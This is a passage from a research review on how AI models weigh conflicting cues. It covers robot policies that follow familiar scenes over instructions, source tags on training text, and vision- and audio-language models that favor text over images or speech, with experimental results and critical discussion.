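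Policies also relied more on familiar scenes than on instructions in LIBERO-CF, a separate benchmark introduced in *When Vision Overrides Language* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026). It sets 50 new tasks in LIBERO scenes, and some of the tasks involve objects absent from the policies' final training. The researchers recorded how often each policy completed the new task and how often it completed the one it had practiced in that scene.

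| Policy | Completes the instructed task | Completes the practiced task |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 0.4% | 78.6% |
| π0 (the predecessor of π0.5) | 9.6% | 45.0% |
| π0.5 | 13.2% | 60.9% |

The policies probably failed so often partly because they had never practiced these tasks and lacked the skills. But with the object from the practiced task in view, they also failed at some tasks they were able to do. When Fang and colleagues removed that object from one group of scenes, average success on the new instructions doubled, from 20% to 40%.

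### A colored square that no policy learned

The contrast between suites is a correlation, because the suites differ in more than what the instruction adds. To test the cause directly, Xie and Alanwar added the colored tag that their policy failed to learn to the training images. They trained the base OpenVLA model on the 428 LIBERO-Goal demonstrations. The tag was a square in the corner of every main-camera image, with a different color for each of the ten tasks. A control run used the same demonstrations without the square.

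When the square indicated one task and the instruction another, the policy followed the instruction in 92% of episodes, compared with 93% for the control. Unlike the layout in LIBERO-Object, the square did not draw the policy away from the instruction, which suggests that predictivity alone does not determine reliance.

When the instruction was unreadable, the policy completed the task that the square indicated in only 7–8% of episodes, against 3–6% for the control, so it had learned almost nothing about the square. If it had learned what the square meant but relied on the instruction when both were available, it should have used the square once the instruction was unreadable.

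Xie and Alanwar attribute this to pretraining, during which the base model had already learned to act on instructions. This is a case of blocking, with pretraining corresponding to the earlier trials.

This explanation is plausible, but the experiment does not rule out others. The square was 32 pixels wide in an image 256 pixels wide, so it covered about 1.6% of the picture, and it never appeared in the wrist camera's images. Its colors were also matched to tasks arbitrarily, so a policy had to learn ten pairings to use it, whereas a policy has to use the layout anyway to find the object it must grasp. The training method may also have mattered. Xie and Alanwar used low-rank fine-tuning, which restricts how far the weights can change, for about 15,000 steps. A third run with the square and no instructions would have shown whether the policy could learn to use the square at all under these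 conditions.

The idea of a head start is also hard to refute as it stands. The base model's experience with instructions did not stop the LIBERO-Object policies from coming to rely on the layout. Xie and Alanwar say the layout had the advantage in that case because the vision component already represented it. Unless someone measures each cue's head start before training, the idea can fit either outcome.

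### Visual cues that policies did learn

Other policies have learned to rely heavily on redundant visual cues. In *When Listening Becomes Easier*, Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues (2026) trained policies on pairs of tasks, each with its own visual cue, and then paired each task's cue with the other task's instruction. In one experiment, the cue was the camera's viewpoint in two LIBERO-Spatial tasks. In another, which used a different simulator, it was a brown or white background. The table shows how often the policies attempted the task that matched the cue instead of the instruction.

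| Policy | Viewpoint as the cue | Background as the cue |
|---|---|---|
| π0 | 99% | 100% |
| π0.5 | 100% | 100% |
| SmolVLA with an older vision-language model | 45% | 100% |
| SmolVLA without pretraining on movements | 17% | 100% |
| SmolVLA | 0% | 0% |

SmolVLA had a cue-following rate of zero in both experiments, but it completed the instructed task on only 10% of crossed episodes in the viewpoint experiment and 5% in the background experiment. Because it did neither task properly in most episodes, its low rate of cue-following is not evidence that it follows instructions.

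SmolVLA normally comes with a movement component already trained on other robot data. When Gerigk and colleagues started that component from random weights, cue-following in the background experiment rose from 0% to 100%. This supports the head-start explanation more directly than the planted-square result does, because only the earlier training differed. But π0 and π0.5 also had such pretraining and followed the cue almost every time, so a head start is not enough to protect a policy. The choice of underlying vision-language model also made a large difference, but the model's general benchmark scores did not predict how well the policy would resist the cue.

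The other comparison varied the size of the cue. On a real robot, Gerigk and colleagues paired a green cup with one task and a purple cup with the other. When the cup's color contradicted the instruction, SmolVLA never followed the color, while the version with the older vision-language model followed it in 17.5% of episodes. They then trained new policies with a blue towel behind the purple cup. The towel added no information, since the cup's color already identified the task, but it filled much more of the picture. With the towel, SmolVLA followed the cue over the instruction in 27.5% of episodes, and the other version did so in 100%.

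Hermann and colleagues' work on availability would predict this result, though Gerigk and colleagues trained only one policy per condition. The result also makes the planted square's small size a serious alternative to the head-start explanation. A colored background instead of the square might have given a different result.

### When the instruction overrides the camera

The preceding experiments showed the danger of a policy relying on the scene and neglecting the instruction. In *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) found the opposite problem in some of the same policies. They swapped the positions of the requested object and another object, left the instruction unchanged, and recorded where the robot's gripper first closed. Five of the six policies almost always reached for the requested object's position in training, where the other object now stood. The sixth, π0.5,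 usually did the same, but it reached the moved object in 42 of 200 episodes.

The arm could have gone to the old place because of the familiar scene or because of the words in the instruction. To separate the two, Zhang and colleagues requested a different object in the same scene. The policies OpenVLA-OFT, SmolVLA and TurboVLA still went to the scene's usual target. The three policies of the π family generally went to the place where the newly requested object had stood in its own training scenes. Their movements depended on the instruction, but it determined which location from training they reached for, instead of which object in the picture. This could account for some of the episodes in which π0.5 completed neither task in Xie and Alanwar's test, since an object's old place may now be empty or hold something else.

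Fang and colleagues attribute π0.5's failures to reliance on vision, while Zhang and colleagues attribute them mostly to reliance on the instruction. They can both be right because they tested different requests, and some requests in LIBERO-CF name objects for which the policy had no remembered place. When an object's old place is also the scene's usual target, both shortcuts produce the same movement, so counting only completed tasks cannot show which one the policy used.

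A policy may also use the camera to aim the arm but not to choose which object to aim at. Chen, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories*, examined 381 attempts by π0.5 under changed scenes and instructions. In 69% the robot repeated a movement from its training, whether for the original task, another task or a mixture of tasks, and in 27% it did what the change required or came close. When they moved the target by 10 centimeters, the arm followed it. In nine attempts they swapped two objects and also shifted them. Each time, the arm went to the wrong object, which had taken the target's place, and followed it to its shifted position.

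Zhang and colleagues then looked for the conflict inside π0.5. The instruction can affect the movement by two routes. The movement component can read from the image-processing parts of the network after they have taken in the object's name, or it can read the instruction directly. The researchers blocked each route in turn and counted how often the gripper reached the moved object. They used a stricter count than before, under which the unmodified policy succeeded 29 times out of 200.

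| Condition | Gripper reaches the requested object |
|---|---|
| Object moved, both routes open | 29 of 200 |
| Object moved, route through the image blocked | 0 of 200 |
| Object moved, direct route blocked | 64 of 200 |
| Object in its usual place, direct route blocked | 199 of 200 |

So the policy could locate the moved object, and this information influenced its movements, but the direct route usually overrode it. In the familiar scenes, blocking the direct route had almost no effect, because both routes led to the same place. Someone who ran only that test would have concluded that the direct route was unimportant.

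### Changing what policies rely on

Collecting more demonstrations of the same kind does little to fix this. Chen and colleagues trained on between 25% and 100% of the original LIBERO data, and at every size, success on tests that required a different movement stayed at least 34 points below success on ordinary tests. Liu, Sima and colleagues similarly report in *PerturBot* (2026) that more demonstrations can raise task success while leaving shortcuts intact. The theory predicts this for examples in which the cues agree.

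Chen and colleagues added demonstrations in which the same instruction requires different movements in different scenes. They tested this on a real robot arm, keeping the total at 400 demonstrations. When all 400 came from one layout, the robot succeeded on 3 of 40 attempts with objects in new positions. Spreading them over four layouts raised this to 30, and a training procedure that processed matching demonstrations together raised it to 35. Success in the familiar layout fell from 40 of 40 to 37.

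The improvement was narrower in simulation. With objects swapped, π0.5's average success rose from 36% to 59%, but with a new target named in the instruction it rose only from 21% to 28%. The added data had varied the positions of objects much more than the requests in the instructions. The added scenes also have to look different from the originals in the policy's input images. In an early attempt, Chen and colleagues mirrored scenes from front to back, which changed the correct movement but left the main landmarks in similar parts of the image. Success on the ordinary tasks fell from 94% to 24%.

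Gerigk and colleagues changed the training instead of the data. Their method, task scrubbing, adds a small classifier that predicts the task from the policy's visual features, and trains the visual part of the policy to make the classifier fail. This keeps changing how the visual features encode the task, so the instruction becomes the more consistent signal. In the viewpoint experiment, task scrubbing cut π0's cue-following from 99% to 0% and raised its success on crossed episodes from 0% to 48%, with almost no loss on ordinary ones. It was less reliable for π0.5. One of three training runs kept following the cue about 90% of the time, and average success on ordinary episodes fell from 66% to 45%.

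After scrubbing, probes could still recover the task from the visual features, so the method changed what the policy used without erasing the information. A more obvious remedy, penalizing the movement component for attending to the image, worked worse. With that penalty, π0 still followed the cue on 68% of crossed episodes, which suggests that attention is not a reliable measure of reliance. Scrubbing also has a practical weakness, because Gerigk and colleagues chose its strength partly from results on the crossed episodes, and a developer who does not already suspect a particular cue would have no such episodes.

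Training a model to rely more on one source can also make it rely less on another. Lian and colleagues' method, LangForce, rewards a policy during training when its actions carry information about the instruction beyond what the scene reveals. It raised average success from 55.2% to 66.5% on a benchmark whose scenes looked different from the training data. *APT* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) later compared LangForce with π0.5 on altered LIBERO tasks. When the instruction named a new target in the LIBERO-Spatial suite, LangForce succeeded on 48% of attempts and π0.5 on 1%. When the objects moved but the instruction stayed the same, LangForce did worse, succeeding on 11% of attempts compared with 20% for π0.5. Xu and colleagues suggest that stronger coupling to language reduced LangForce's use of visual information, though the two policies also differ in other ways.

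Zhang and colleagues saw a similar cost with a method from Fang and colleagues that needs no extra training. It runs the policy with and without the instruction and exaggerates the difference between the two movements:

$$a = a_{\text{without}} + \omega\,(a_{\text{with}} - a_{\text{without}}),$$

where a value of $\omega$ above 1 strengthens the instruction's effect. On LIBERO-CF this raised π0.5's success from 13.2% to 16.8%, or to 21.7% with a separately trained policy that never sees instructions. But the formula strengthens everything the instruction does, including the pull toward an object's old place. When Zhang and colleagues applied it to a can of soup that they had moved, π0.5 reached the can in 5 of 50 episodes, down from 21. Their own method strengthens the route through the image and suppresses the direct route. On the LIBERO-Object tasks with moved objects, it raised task success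 from 16.6% to 40.8%.

Scores are safest to compare within a single paper. Xu and colleagues report a score of 1% for π0.5 on new targets in LIBERO-Spatial. Chen and colleagues report 53% after correcting how the benchmark passes the instruction to the policy, though the two groups may also have used different versions of π0.5.

### Tags on training text

In the robot experiments, cues compete to determine what a policy does, but in language-model training, a cue about a text's source can instead affect how much the model learns from the text. Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues gave an early demonstration of this in 2023, and the final version appeared in 2024 as *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*.

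The main experiment used Pythia, a small language model by today's standards with 2.8 billion parameters, and facts about 4,000 famous people. The researchers replaced each person's name with a random alias. Some training texts were definitions that linked an alias to a person, for example "xyz" to Cleopatra. Others were questions and answers about the alias, such as what xyz did for a living. Every definition began with one of two meaningless six-character tags. Definitions with the reliable tag agreed with the questions and answers, while those with the unreliable tag contradicted them. For example, if an unreliable definition linked "abc" to Socrates, the answers about abc described somebody else.

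In a second stage, the researchers trained the model on definitions of new aliases, again with the two tags but without questions. When they then asked about these aliases, the model answered more accurately if the definition had carried the reliable tag. The difference was small but persisted across 20 repetitions with new random tags and aliases.

Nothing in the second stage rewarded this difference. The model learned to predict both kinds of definition equally well, but it relied more on those with the reliable tag when it answered questions. Krasheninnikov and colleagues call the effect implicit meta-learning, because ordinary training on the first set of texts had changed how the model learned from the second.

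The model could also learn to rely on the tag instead of checking a statement against the rest of the data. The researchers varied how often the tag was right in the first stage. When it was right half the time, the model ignored it and absorbed definitions based on whether they agreed with the questions and answers. When it was right 95% of the time, the model absorbed false definitions with the reliable tag more than true definitions with the unreliable one, even though answers in the training data contradicted the false ones.

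The effect first became noticeable in models with 1 billion parameters and grew with model size. It weakened with larger training batches and nearly disappeared when the model processed all the data at once, but general performance fell too, so batch size may not be the cause. The effect also appeared, weakly, in a small language model trained from scratch and in an image classifier. When the researchers asked directly for the person behind an alias, the model did better on definitions with a third tag that was new to it than on those with the reliable tag. The researchers had no explanation for this result, which does not fit a simple explanation based on trust.

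Krasheninnikov and colleagues considered two mechanisms. The first is that training may bring the model to a state in which learning a definition with the reliable tag also improves its answers to related questions. They found some support for this, because the weight changes that a definition and its questions would produce were more similar in direction when the definition had the reliable tag. The second is that the model may store the two kinds of definition differently and retrieve mainly the reliable kind. In the standard setup, however, a probe could not tell from the model's activations as it answered which tag an alias's definition had carried.

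Later evidence points the same way when usefulness depends on how often the training data covers a subject, rather than on whether statements are true. According to Krasheninnikov and colleagues, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) placed a fixed string in front of training documents that were useful in this sense, and the model then answered questions about those documents better.

A web page's address is a natural tag of this kind. Krasheninnikov and colleagues motivate their work by contrasting Wikipedia, whose articles help predict many other texts, with the message board 4chan, whose posts help less. If a developer keeps addresses attached during pretraining, the model may learn that difference and absorb more from the better sites. A false page under a trusted address could also have more influence than its content deserves, as the false definitions did. It is hard to predict the strength of either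 effect from these experiments, which used synthetic data and tags that were right far more consistently than any website. These training results also concern only what a model learns from labeled text during training, and a model may treat a source label in its prompt quite differently. When the researchers put the definitions in the prompt instead of the training data, the model used them, but the tags no longer produced the effect.

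## Conflict experiments: text against image and sound

People who judged a ridge by sight and touch weighted each sense almost as an ideal observer would. An ideal observer is a hypothetical judge that makes the best possible use of noisy information. Researchers now hold models to the same standard when an image and a text disagree.

Suppose an image suggests the value $x_v$ for some quantity and a text suggests $x_t$, with typical errors (standard deviations) of $\sigma_v$ and $\sigma_t$. The ideal observer weights each estimate by the inverse of its variance:

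$$\hat{x} = w_v x_v + (1 - w_v)\,x_t, \qquad w_v = \frac{1/\sigma_v^2}{1/\sigma_v^2 + 1/\sigma_t^2}.$$

This weighting gives the smallest average squared error if both estimates are right on average and their errors are independent. For example, suppose an image places a marker at 0.40 on a line, with a typical error of 0.05, and a sentence places it at 0.50, with a typical error of 0.10. The image gets a weight of 0.8, and the combined estimate is 0.42. Its typical error is 0.045, slightly better than the image alone. If blur doubles the image's error to 0.10, the weights become equal and the estimate moves to 0.45. If blur doubles the error again, the image's weight falls to 0.2 and the estimate moves to 0.48. The ideal observer gradually shifts its reliance to the other source as one gets worse.

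Averaging two sources makes sense when they give positions or sizes, but not when one is a picture of a dog and the other is the caption "a photo of a cat". Most conflict experiments on AI models use conflicts of the second kind, and they usually report how often the model's answer matched each source.

### Blind faith in text, or in images

Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Words or Vision*, asked ten vision-language models about images paired with contradictory text. The models tended to follow the text, which the researchers called "blind faith in text". The general term for following text over a conflicting image or sound is text dominance.

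Other models favoured the image. In *How Do Vision-Language Models Process Conflicting Information Across Modalities?*, Hua, Yun and Pavlick (2025) paired images with wrong captions and asked four models to report either what the image showed or what the caption said. Nearly every model did worse than when it had only the source it was asked to report, and most of its errors were the other source's answer. But InstructBLIP and LLaVA-OneVision lost far more accuracy when reporting the caption than when reporting the image, so their bias was towards the image. Deng and colleagues could not have found this bias, because they never asked models to report the text.

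The same model can also favor the image on one dataset and the text on another. When Hua and colleagues asked Qwen2.5-VL what was in the image, it was right 92% of the time on Pascal VOC, a set of ordinary photographs, and 35% of the time on CIFAR-10. CIFAR-10 images are only 32 by 32 pixels, so they may have been weaker evidence. Counting how often each source wins doesn't show whether a model undervalues images or can hardly make them out.

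### Adding up the evidence

In *Vision-Language Models Integrate Conflicting Evidence Like Biased Bayesian Observers*, Barua, Mahowald and Rudman (2026) tried to separate these two explanations. They used 2,765 conflicts, each with a question, an image that supported one answer and a short passage that supported another. For the question "What color is the sky?", the image showed a clear blue sky and the passage described a gray one. The images came from collections of scanned documents (DocVQA), everyday photographs (VQAv2) and real-world scenes (RealworldQA).

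The researchers varied the quality of each source across six levels, blurring the image by 0 to 32 pixels and replacing 0% to 100% of the words in the passage with random ones. They tested every conflict under all 36 combinations on four small models with openly available weights: Qwen2.5-VL-3B, Qwen3.5-4B, Gemma3-4B and GLM-4.6V-Flash.

Instead of recording only which answer won, they recorded how strongly the model preferred it:

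$$s = \ln \frac{P(\text{the text's answer})}{P(\text{the image's answer})}.$$

A score of 0 means the model considers the two answers equally likely. At +2 the text's answer is about seven times as likely as the image's, and at −2 the reverse is true. For each conflict, the researchers measured this score with both sources present, with the passage alone, with the image alone, and with only the question. The passage-only and image-only scores are single-channel preference scores. The question-only score, written $\pi_0$, is the model's prior preference, before it has any evidence.

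Subtracting $\pi_0$ from a single-channel score gives the evidence strength of that source, which is how far it moves the model when presented alone. For the text this is $e_T$, usually positive, and for the image $e_V$, usually negative. If the model treats the two sources as independent evidence, Bayes' rule says that the strengths simply add up. Barua and colleagues allowed each source its own weight:

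$$s = \pi_0 + \beta_T e_T + \beta_V e_V.$$

Unlike in the marker example, reliability enters this equation through the evidence terms. Blurring an image makes $e_V$ smaller, so an ideal observer would keep both weights at 1. The ratio $\beta_T/\beta_V$ measures integration bias, the weight a model gives one source beyond what the strength of that source's evidence explains. A ratio above 1 means the model favors text.

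The researchers estimated the two weights from the 11 conditions where at most one source was degraded. They then predicted the scores for new conflicts in the 25 conditions where both were degraded. The table gives the share of the variation in scores that each rule explained ($R^2$).

| Rule | Qwen2.5-VL-3B | Qwen3.5-4B | Gemma3-4B | GLM-4.6V-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow whichever source gives the stronger preference alone | 0.61 | 0.45 | 0.47 | 0.59 |
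| Add both sources at full weight | 0.72 | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.63 |
| Weighted sum | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.86 |
| Weighted sum, with each source's effect depending on the other | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.86 |
| Weighted sum, with a free weight on the prior and a constant | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.69 | 0.87 |

The weighted sum clearly beat the two simpler rules, and more complicated rules added almost nothing. In a separate comparison on all 36 conditions, a random forest, which can learn nearly any pattern from the same scores, gained at most 0.015. The fit was worst for Gemma3-4B, leaving about 30% of the variation unexplained, and rose to 0.76 for the larger Gemma3-12B.

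If the weights are fixed for each model and only the evidence varies with the input, the same weights should work for other kinds of damage. Barua and colleagues tested this by blacking out random pixels and by rewriting the passages to give gradually weaker support for their answers. One passage first stated that the brand name "Rossignol" was clearly visible on a pair of skis. Later versions mentioned partial lettering, then a French brand, and finally no brand. Weights estimated from blur and random words predicted preferences in the new conditions almost as well as weights re-estimated for those conditions, and the $R^2$ values differed by at most 0.021 for every model.

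### How text wins with the smaller weight

Suppose a model has no prior preference and weights of 0.6 for text and 1 for images, so it favors images. The image supplies evidence of −2. If the text supplies evidence of 3, the score is

$$0.6 \times 3 + 1 \times (-2) = -0.2,$$

and the image narrowly wins. If the text supplies 6, the score is $3.6 - 2 = 1.6$, and the text's answer is about five times as likely as the image's. The text wins whenever its evidence exceeds 3.33, although the model discounts text by 40% and does not discount the image at all.

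Qwen3.5-4B behaved much like this hypothetical model. These are its averages with undamaged inputs, along with each source's contribution after weighting.

| Collection | Text evidence | Image evidence | Text after weighting | Image after weighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scanned documents | 4.4 | −3.0 | 2.4 | −2.5 |
| Everyday photographs | 6.1 | −3.0 | 2.6 | −2.3 |
| Real-world scenes | 4.8 | −1.7 | 2.3 | −1.2 |

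The model weighted images more heavily than text in all three collections. It leaned towards the image on scanned documents but towards the text on real-world scenes, mainly because the scenes gave it much weaker visual evidence.

Text was the stronger evidence for every model in every collection, by a factor of 1.4 to 3.8. One reason is that the passages in the researchers' conflicts usually state their answer, while the model has to work out the answer from the image. On undamaged items, the models preferred the passage's answer 92–96% of the time when given only the passage, but the image's answer only 69–91% of the time when given only the image. So on some of the items where a model favored the text, it could not read the image correctly even without a conflicting passage.

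Integration bias differed between models. The ratio of text weight to image weight was 0.56–0.68 for Qwen3.5-4B and GLM-4.6V-Flash, 0.96–1.27 for Gemma3-4B and 1.06–1.45 for Qwen2.5-VL-3B. The lean towards text disappeared in larger versions of the last two models, with ratios of 0.97–1.03 for Qwen2.5-VL-7B and 0.80–0.90 for Gemma3-12B. On this evidence, "blind faith in text" mostly describes how strong the text was, at least for small models.

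GPT-5 tended to follow the clinical text over the X-ray. This could likewise be because it got only weak evidence from the X-ray or because it gives images little weight. It read the X-ray less accurately than the text, but accuracy alone does not show how strong its preferences are.

Barua and colleagues estimated the rule's weights from behavior, and their theory does not explain why one model favors images and another does not. Random error in the single-channel scores also makes the estimated weights too small. When the researchers averaged over items first, which reduces this error, Qwen2.5-VL-3B's bias towards text on real-world scenes shrank from 1.44 to 1.09, while the bias towards images in Qwen3.5-4B and GLM-4.6V-Flash remained. All the items were conflicts, so the weights may differ when the sources agree. The score also only approximates what a model would write. When the models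 picked an option after reasoning, their choice matched the score in 75–82% of the cases where it did not depend on the order of the options.

### Averaging or copying

If a model gives the image a weight of 0.3, it could be moving every answer 30% of the way from the text's value to the image's, or it could be copying the text 70% of the time and reading the image the rest. With the text at 0.60 and the image at 0.50, the average answer is 0.57 in both cases. But if the two sources are independent and equally reliable, averaging them halves the variance of the error, whereas picking one each time leaves it unchanged.

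Xie and Alanwar ran an experiment in which models could average the two sources. Each model estimated the position of a red marker on a ruled line from 0 to 1. The image showed the marker as a blob, which the researchers made wider and noisier over six levels. A sentence gave the position exactly or as a range, such as "between 0.4 and 0.5", with six levels of precision. In the conflict trials, the two sources disagreed by 0.05 or 0.10. The researchers calculated the ideal weight for each source from the model's errors when it had only one source, and compared these weights with the ones that best explained its answers when it had both.

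The comparison yields a slope, which is 1 if the model's weight on the image rises by as much as the ideal weight does, and 0 if the model does not adjust.

| Model | Slope, treating the text's error as a bell curve | Slope, treating the stated range as a hard limit |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.99 | 0.69 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 0.99 | 0.82 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.64 | 0.43 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 0.61 | 0.35 |
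| Idefics3-8B | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| Phi-4-multimodal | 0.23 | 0.11 |

All six models shifted towards the more reliable source, as in Barua and colleagues' experiment. How close they came to the ideal depends on how one reads the sentence. The inverse-variance formula assumes bell-shaped errors, and by that standard two models adjusted almost perfectly. But "between 0.4 and 0.5", read literally, rules out 0.55 entirely, which calls for a different weighting of the sources, and every model fell short of this stricter standard.

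The slopes also make the models appear to average the text and image more than they did. Depending on the model, between 39% and 78% of answers were exactly the midpoint of the stated range. Some of this copying was appropriate, since one of the six levels gave the exact position. But in many conditions, an intermediate weight meant that the model copied the text on most trials and used the image on the others.

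This result may be compatible with Barua and colleagues' results, which favored a weighted sum over a rule that follows only one source, because the two experiments measured different things. Barua and colleagues looked at the probabilities behind a choice between two answers, while Xie and Alanwar recorded only the most likely answer. A model could add up the evidence from both sources, give the text's number a slightly higher probability, and print that number unchanged. This might also explain why Qwen3 switched so sharply from the image's answer to the text's as its image got worse, since the answer changes abruptly when a smoothly changing sum crosses zero. A user who sees only the answer would see a switch either way, but checking the probabilities that a model assigns to all positions in the marker task would show whether it averages the sources before it answers.

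When Xie and Alanwar dropped the instruction in the prompt to combine the two sources, the slope on the stricter standard rose in four of the five models they retested. In Phi-4-multimodal, it rose from 0.11 to 0.29. When they removed the ruler from the picture, which made positions much harder to read, five of the models nearly stopped using the image, giving it average weights of 0.00–0.07. The ideal weights were 0.02–0.20.

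Some models have the opposite problem and cannot disregard a poor image. *Emergent Bayesian Behaviour and Optimal Cue Combination in LLMs* (Ma, Wang and Fountas, 2025) introduced BayesBench, a test in which nine models estimated lengths, positions, distances and durations. In three of the four tasks, the models received an image, a text version, or both. For lengths and positions, the text version was a drawing made of typed characters, so it did not give the answer directly.

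GPT-5 Mini was almost perfect at estimating the distance across a maze from a written description, and much worse from a picture. When given both, it relied too heavily on the picture. For example, if the text has a typical error of 0.01 and the image 0.10, the ideal weight on the image is about 1%. A model that gives it 20% ends up with a typical error of about 0.022, more than twice that of the text alone. GPT-5 Mini was still among the most accurate models overall, so the problem did not show in its overall accuracy.

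Given both sources, Llama-4 Maverick did better than a reliability-weighted average of its answers to each source alone. Ma and colleagues suggest that it combines the sources nonlinearly, and a random forest predicted its answers to the two together better than any weighted average. Having both versions may also have helped the model read each one. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o improved with the extra source in two of the three tasks, but a second source often didn't help several other models.

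### Purple bananas

Text can draw a model's answer away from what an image shows, even without making any claim about the image. For example, the word "banana" suggests yellow even in a question that doesn't say what color the banana is. In the weighted-sum rule, this influence is part of the prior $\pi_0$, which Barua and colleagues measured but did not manipulate.

Xie and Alanwar recolored objects in photographs, producing images such as purple bananas and green stop signs. They put a box around the object and asked either "What color is the banana inside the box?" or "What color is the object inside the box?" With clean photographs, the six models mostly followed the image, reporting the color shown on 64–79% of the images. Naming the object lowered the probability of that answer by 0.04–0.09. For objects with no typical color, such as cups and umbrellas, naming the object left the probability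 unchanged or raised it slightly, so the drop came from the typical color rather than the longer description.

As the researchers reduced the color in the photographs, the noun had a larger effect on five of the six models. It lowered the probability of the correct answer by 6–12% in clean images and by 10–36% in images with much weaker color. An observer who combines a fixed prior with weakening evidence would also rely more on the prior. Xie and Alanwar tried to calculate the size of the effect from each model's prior and its reading of the image, but they did not rely on the calculation because it was off by as much as 0.32 even for objects without a typical color.

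### Speech against a transcript

Text dominance also appears in audio-language models. *When Audio-LLMs Don't Listen* (Billa, 2026) introduced ALME, a set of 57,602 conflicts between speech and text in eight languages. Each item pairs a recorded sentence with a transcript in which one detail is wrong, for example "five cats" where the speaker says "three cats". The model chooses between the two versions. The prompt includes a warning that the transcript may be incorrect and an instruction to answer from the audio.

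| Model | Follows the transcript under conflict | Accuracy with audio alone |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 16.6% | 97.2% |
| GPT-4o | 23.2% | 92.7% |
| Ultravox | 48.8% | 82.2% |
| Qwen2-Audio | 63.2% | 77.9% |

To find out whether the models were just bad at following the instruction, Billa replaced the audio with a transcript made by Whisper, a speech-recognition program, so the models had to choose between two texts. Gemini followed the wrong one in only 1.6% of cases, and GPT-4o in 0.9%.

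This comparison slightly favors the text version because it leaves out the 3,855 items on which Whisper got the crucial detail wrong, but that cannot explain the gap. Even if Gemini had followed the false transcript on all of those items, it would still have followed it on about 10.6% of the rest. The same information therefore has less influence as sound than as text.

Billa concludes that the models understand the audio but cannot weigh it properly against text. The results also fit the idea that speech is weaker evidence. Accuracy shows how often the model prefers the right answer with audio alone, not how strongly. Gemini might get 97% of the items right by small margins, and a confident false transcript would then overturn many of those answers even if the model weighted both sources equally. Models that were less accurate with audio alone also followed the transcript more often. But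 accuracy doesn't fully explain how often a model follows the transcript. Gemini was nearly as accurate with Chinese audio (96.2%) as with English (97.7%), yet it followed the transcript in 31.8% of Chinese conflicts and 8.1% of English ones. Measuring single-channel preference scores for audio would show whether Gemini's preferences are weaker in Chinese.

The description of the transcript made a large difference. Billa tried four versions of the prompt with Gemini on 14,369 English and Japanese items.

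| What the prompt says | Follows the transcript: English | Japanese | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| The transcript may contain errors | 8.1% | 30.2% | 19.0% |
| The transcript is deliberately corrupted | 2.0% | 5.7% | 3.8% |
| Ignore the transcript completely | 3.8% | 12.3% | 7.9% |
| The transcript may contain errors; write down what you hear before answering | 19.2% | 47.4% | 33.0% |

Calling the transcript corrupted is a simple fix that seems effective, though part of the improvement may come from elimination rather than from using the audio. Each question had only two options, and the transcript supported one of them, so a model told that the transcript was deliberately altered can pick the other option without using the audio. Giving the same warning with correct transcripts would test this, since a model that used the audio would still answer correctly.

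The increase when the model transcribed first is surprising, because writing down the speech turns it into text, which the model should then weigh equally with the text it was given. Billa suggests that the extra step reinforces the model's dependence on text. A simpler possibility is that the model partly copied the transcript it already had into its own transcription, then answered from that transcription as instructed.

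Billa also tried to reduce text dominance in Ultravox by training it on conflicts where the audio was right. Adjusting only the component that passes audio to the language model raised transcript-following from 49% to 76%. Adjusting the language model itself lowered it to 26%, even for types of error that were not in the training data. Billa takes this as evidence that the problem lies in the language model. But after the language model was adjusted, Ultravox's accuracy with audio alone fell from 80% to 56%, barely above guessing, even though it sided with the audio in about three-quarters of the conflicts. The model may have become worse at handling prompts without a transcript. ALME's standard prompts also warn about errors only when the transcript is wrong, so if the training examples used the same wording, the model may have learned to reject the transcript's option whenever the prompt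 contained the warning.

ALME's models date mostly from 2024. *Text Dominance in Paralinguistic Conflict* (Banerjee, Guntakala and colleagues, 2026) tested six audio models, four of them from 2025 or 2026, on conflicts between a text and a speaker's voice, such as a text that described the speaker as a man when the voice was a woman's. On average the models followed the text 78% of the time, and 86% without the items about sarcasm. One of the newer models had 30 billion parameters, but none was a leading commercial system, so the results are weak evidence of how the best models of late 2026 would do. The rates are also not comparable with ALME's, because tone and identity are harder to recognize than words.

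The conflict can even lie within the recording. Xie and Alanwar describe VoxParadox, a set of 2,000 synthetic clips in which, for example, a young voice says "I am an elderly adult". Twelve models answered questions about the voice correctly 6–31% of the time and gave the answer suggested by the words 64% of the time. Both cues are in the audio, so a preference for typed input over sound cannot explain why the models relied on the words.

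### Where the losing source goes

Probes can show whether a model still represents the source it didn't rely on. Using Pascal VOC, Hua and colleagues trained probes on the models' activations when the image and caption conflicted. After the early layers, the probes could recover both what the image showed and what the caption said with high accuracy, whichever one the question asked about. In the last layers, probes could also detect almost perfectly whether the two matched.

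The answer depended on which source was more prominent. The researchers sorted the activations into clusters and checked whether the clusters matched the image labels or the caption labels better. The difference between the two matches had a correlation of 0.94 with accuracy on the requested source across models, datasets and questions. On Pascal VOC, Qwen2.5-VL's activations regrouped to fit the question, but on CIFAR-100 they stayed grouped by caption even when the question was about the image.

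They then searched Qwen2.5-VL for attention heads that affect the choice. An attention head is a small component that moves information from one position in the input to another. Two kinds stood out when they amplified a head's output. A router head pushed the model towards whichever source the question asked about, while a promotion head always pushed it towards the same source, regardless of the question. The table shows the percentage of correct answers with one head of each type amplified tenfold.

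| Head amplified | CIFAR-10, asked about the image | Pascal VOC, asked about the image | Pascal VOC, asked about the caption |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.5% | 91.7% | 86.0% |
| Router head | 44.5% | 95.2% | 92.3% |
| Image promotion head | 47.5% | 96.3% | 55.0% |
| Caption promotion head | 24.8% | 73.5% | 96.3% |

Boosting the router head improved answers about both sources, whereas boosting either promotion head improved answers about one source and worsened answers about the other. A tenfold boost is far outside normal operation, so the experiment shows that these heads can influence which source the model relies on, but not how much they usually do. Even with the boost, Qwen2.5-VL gave wrong answers about most of the CIFAR-10 images.

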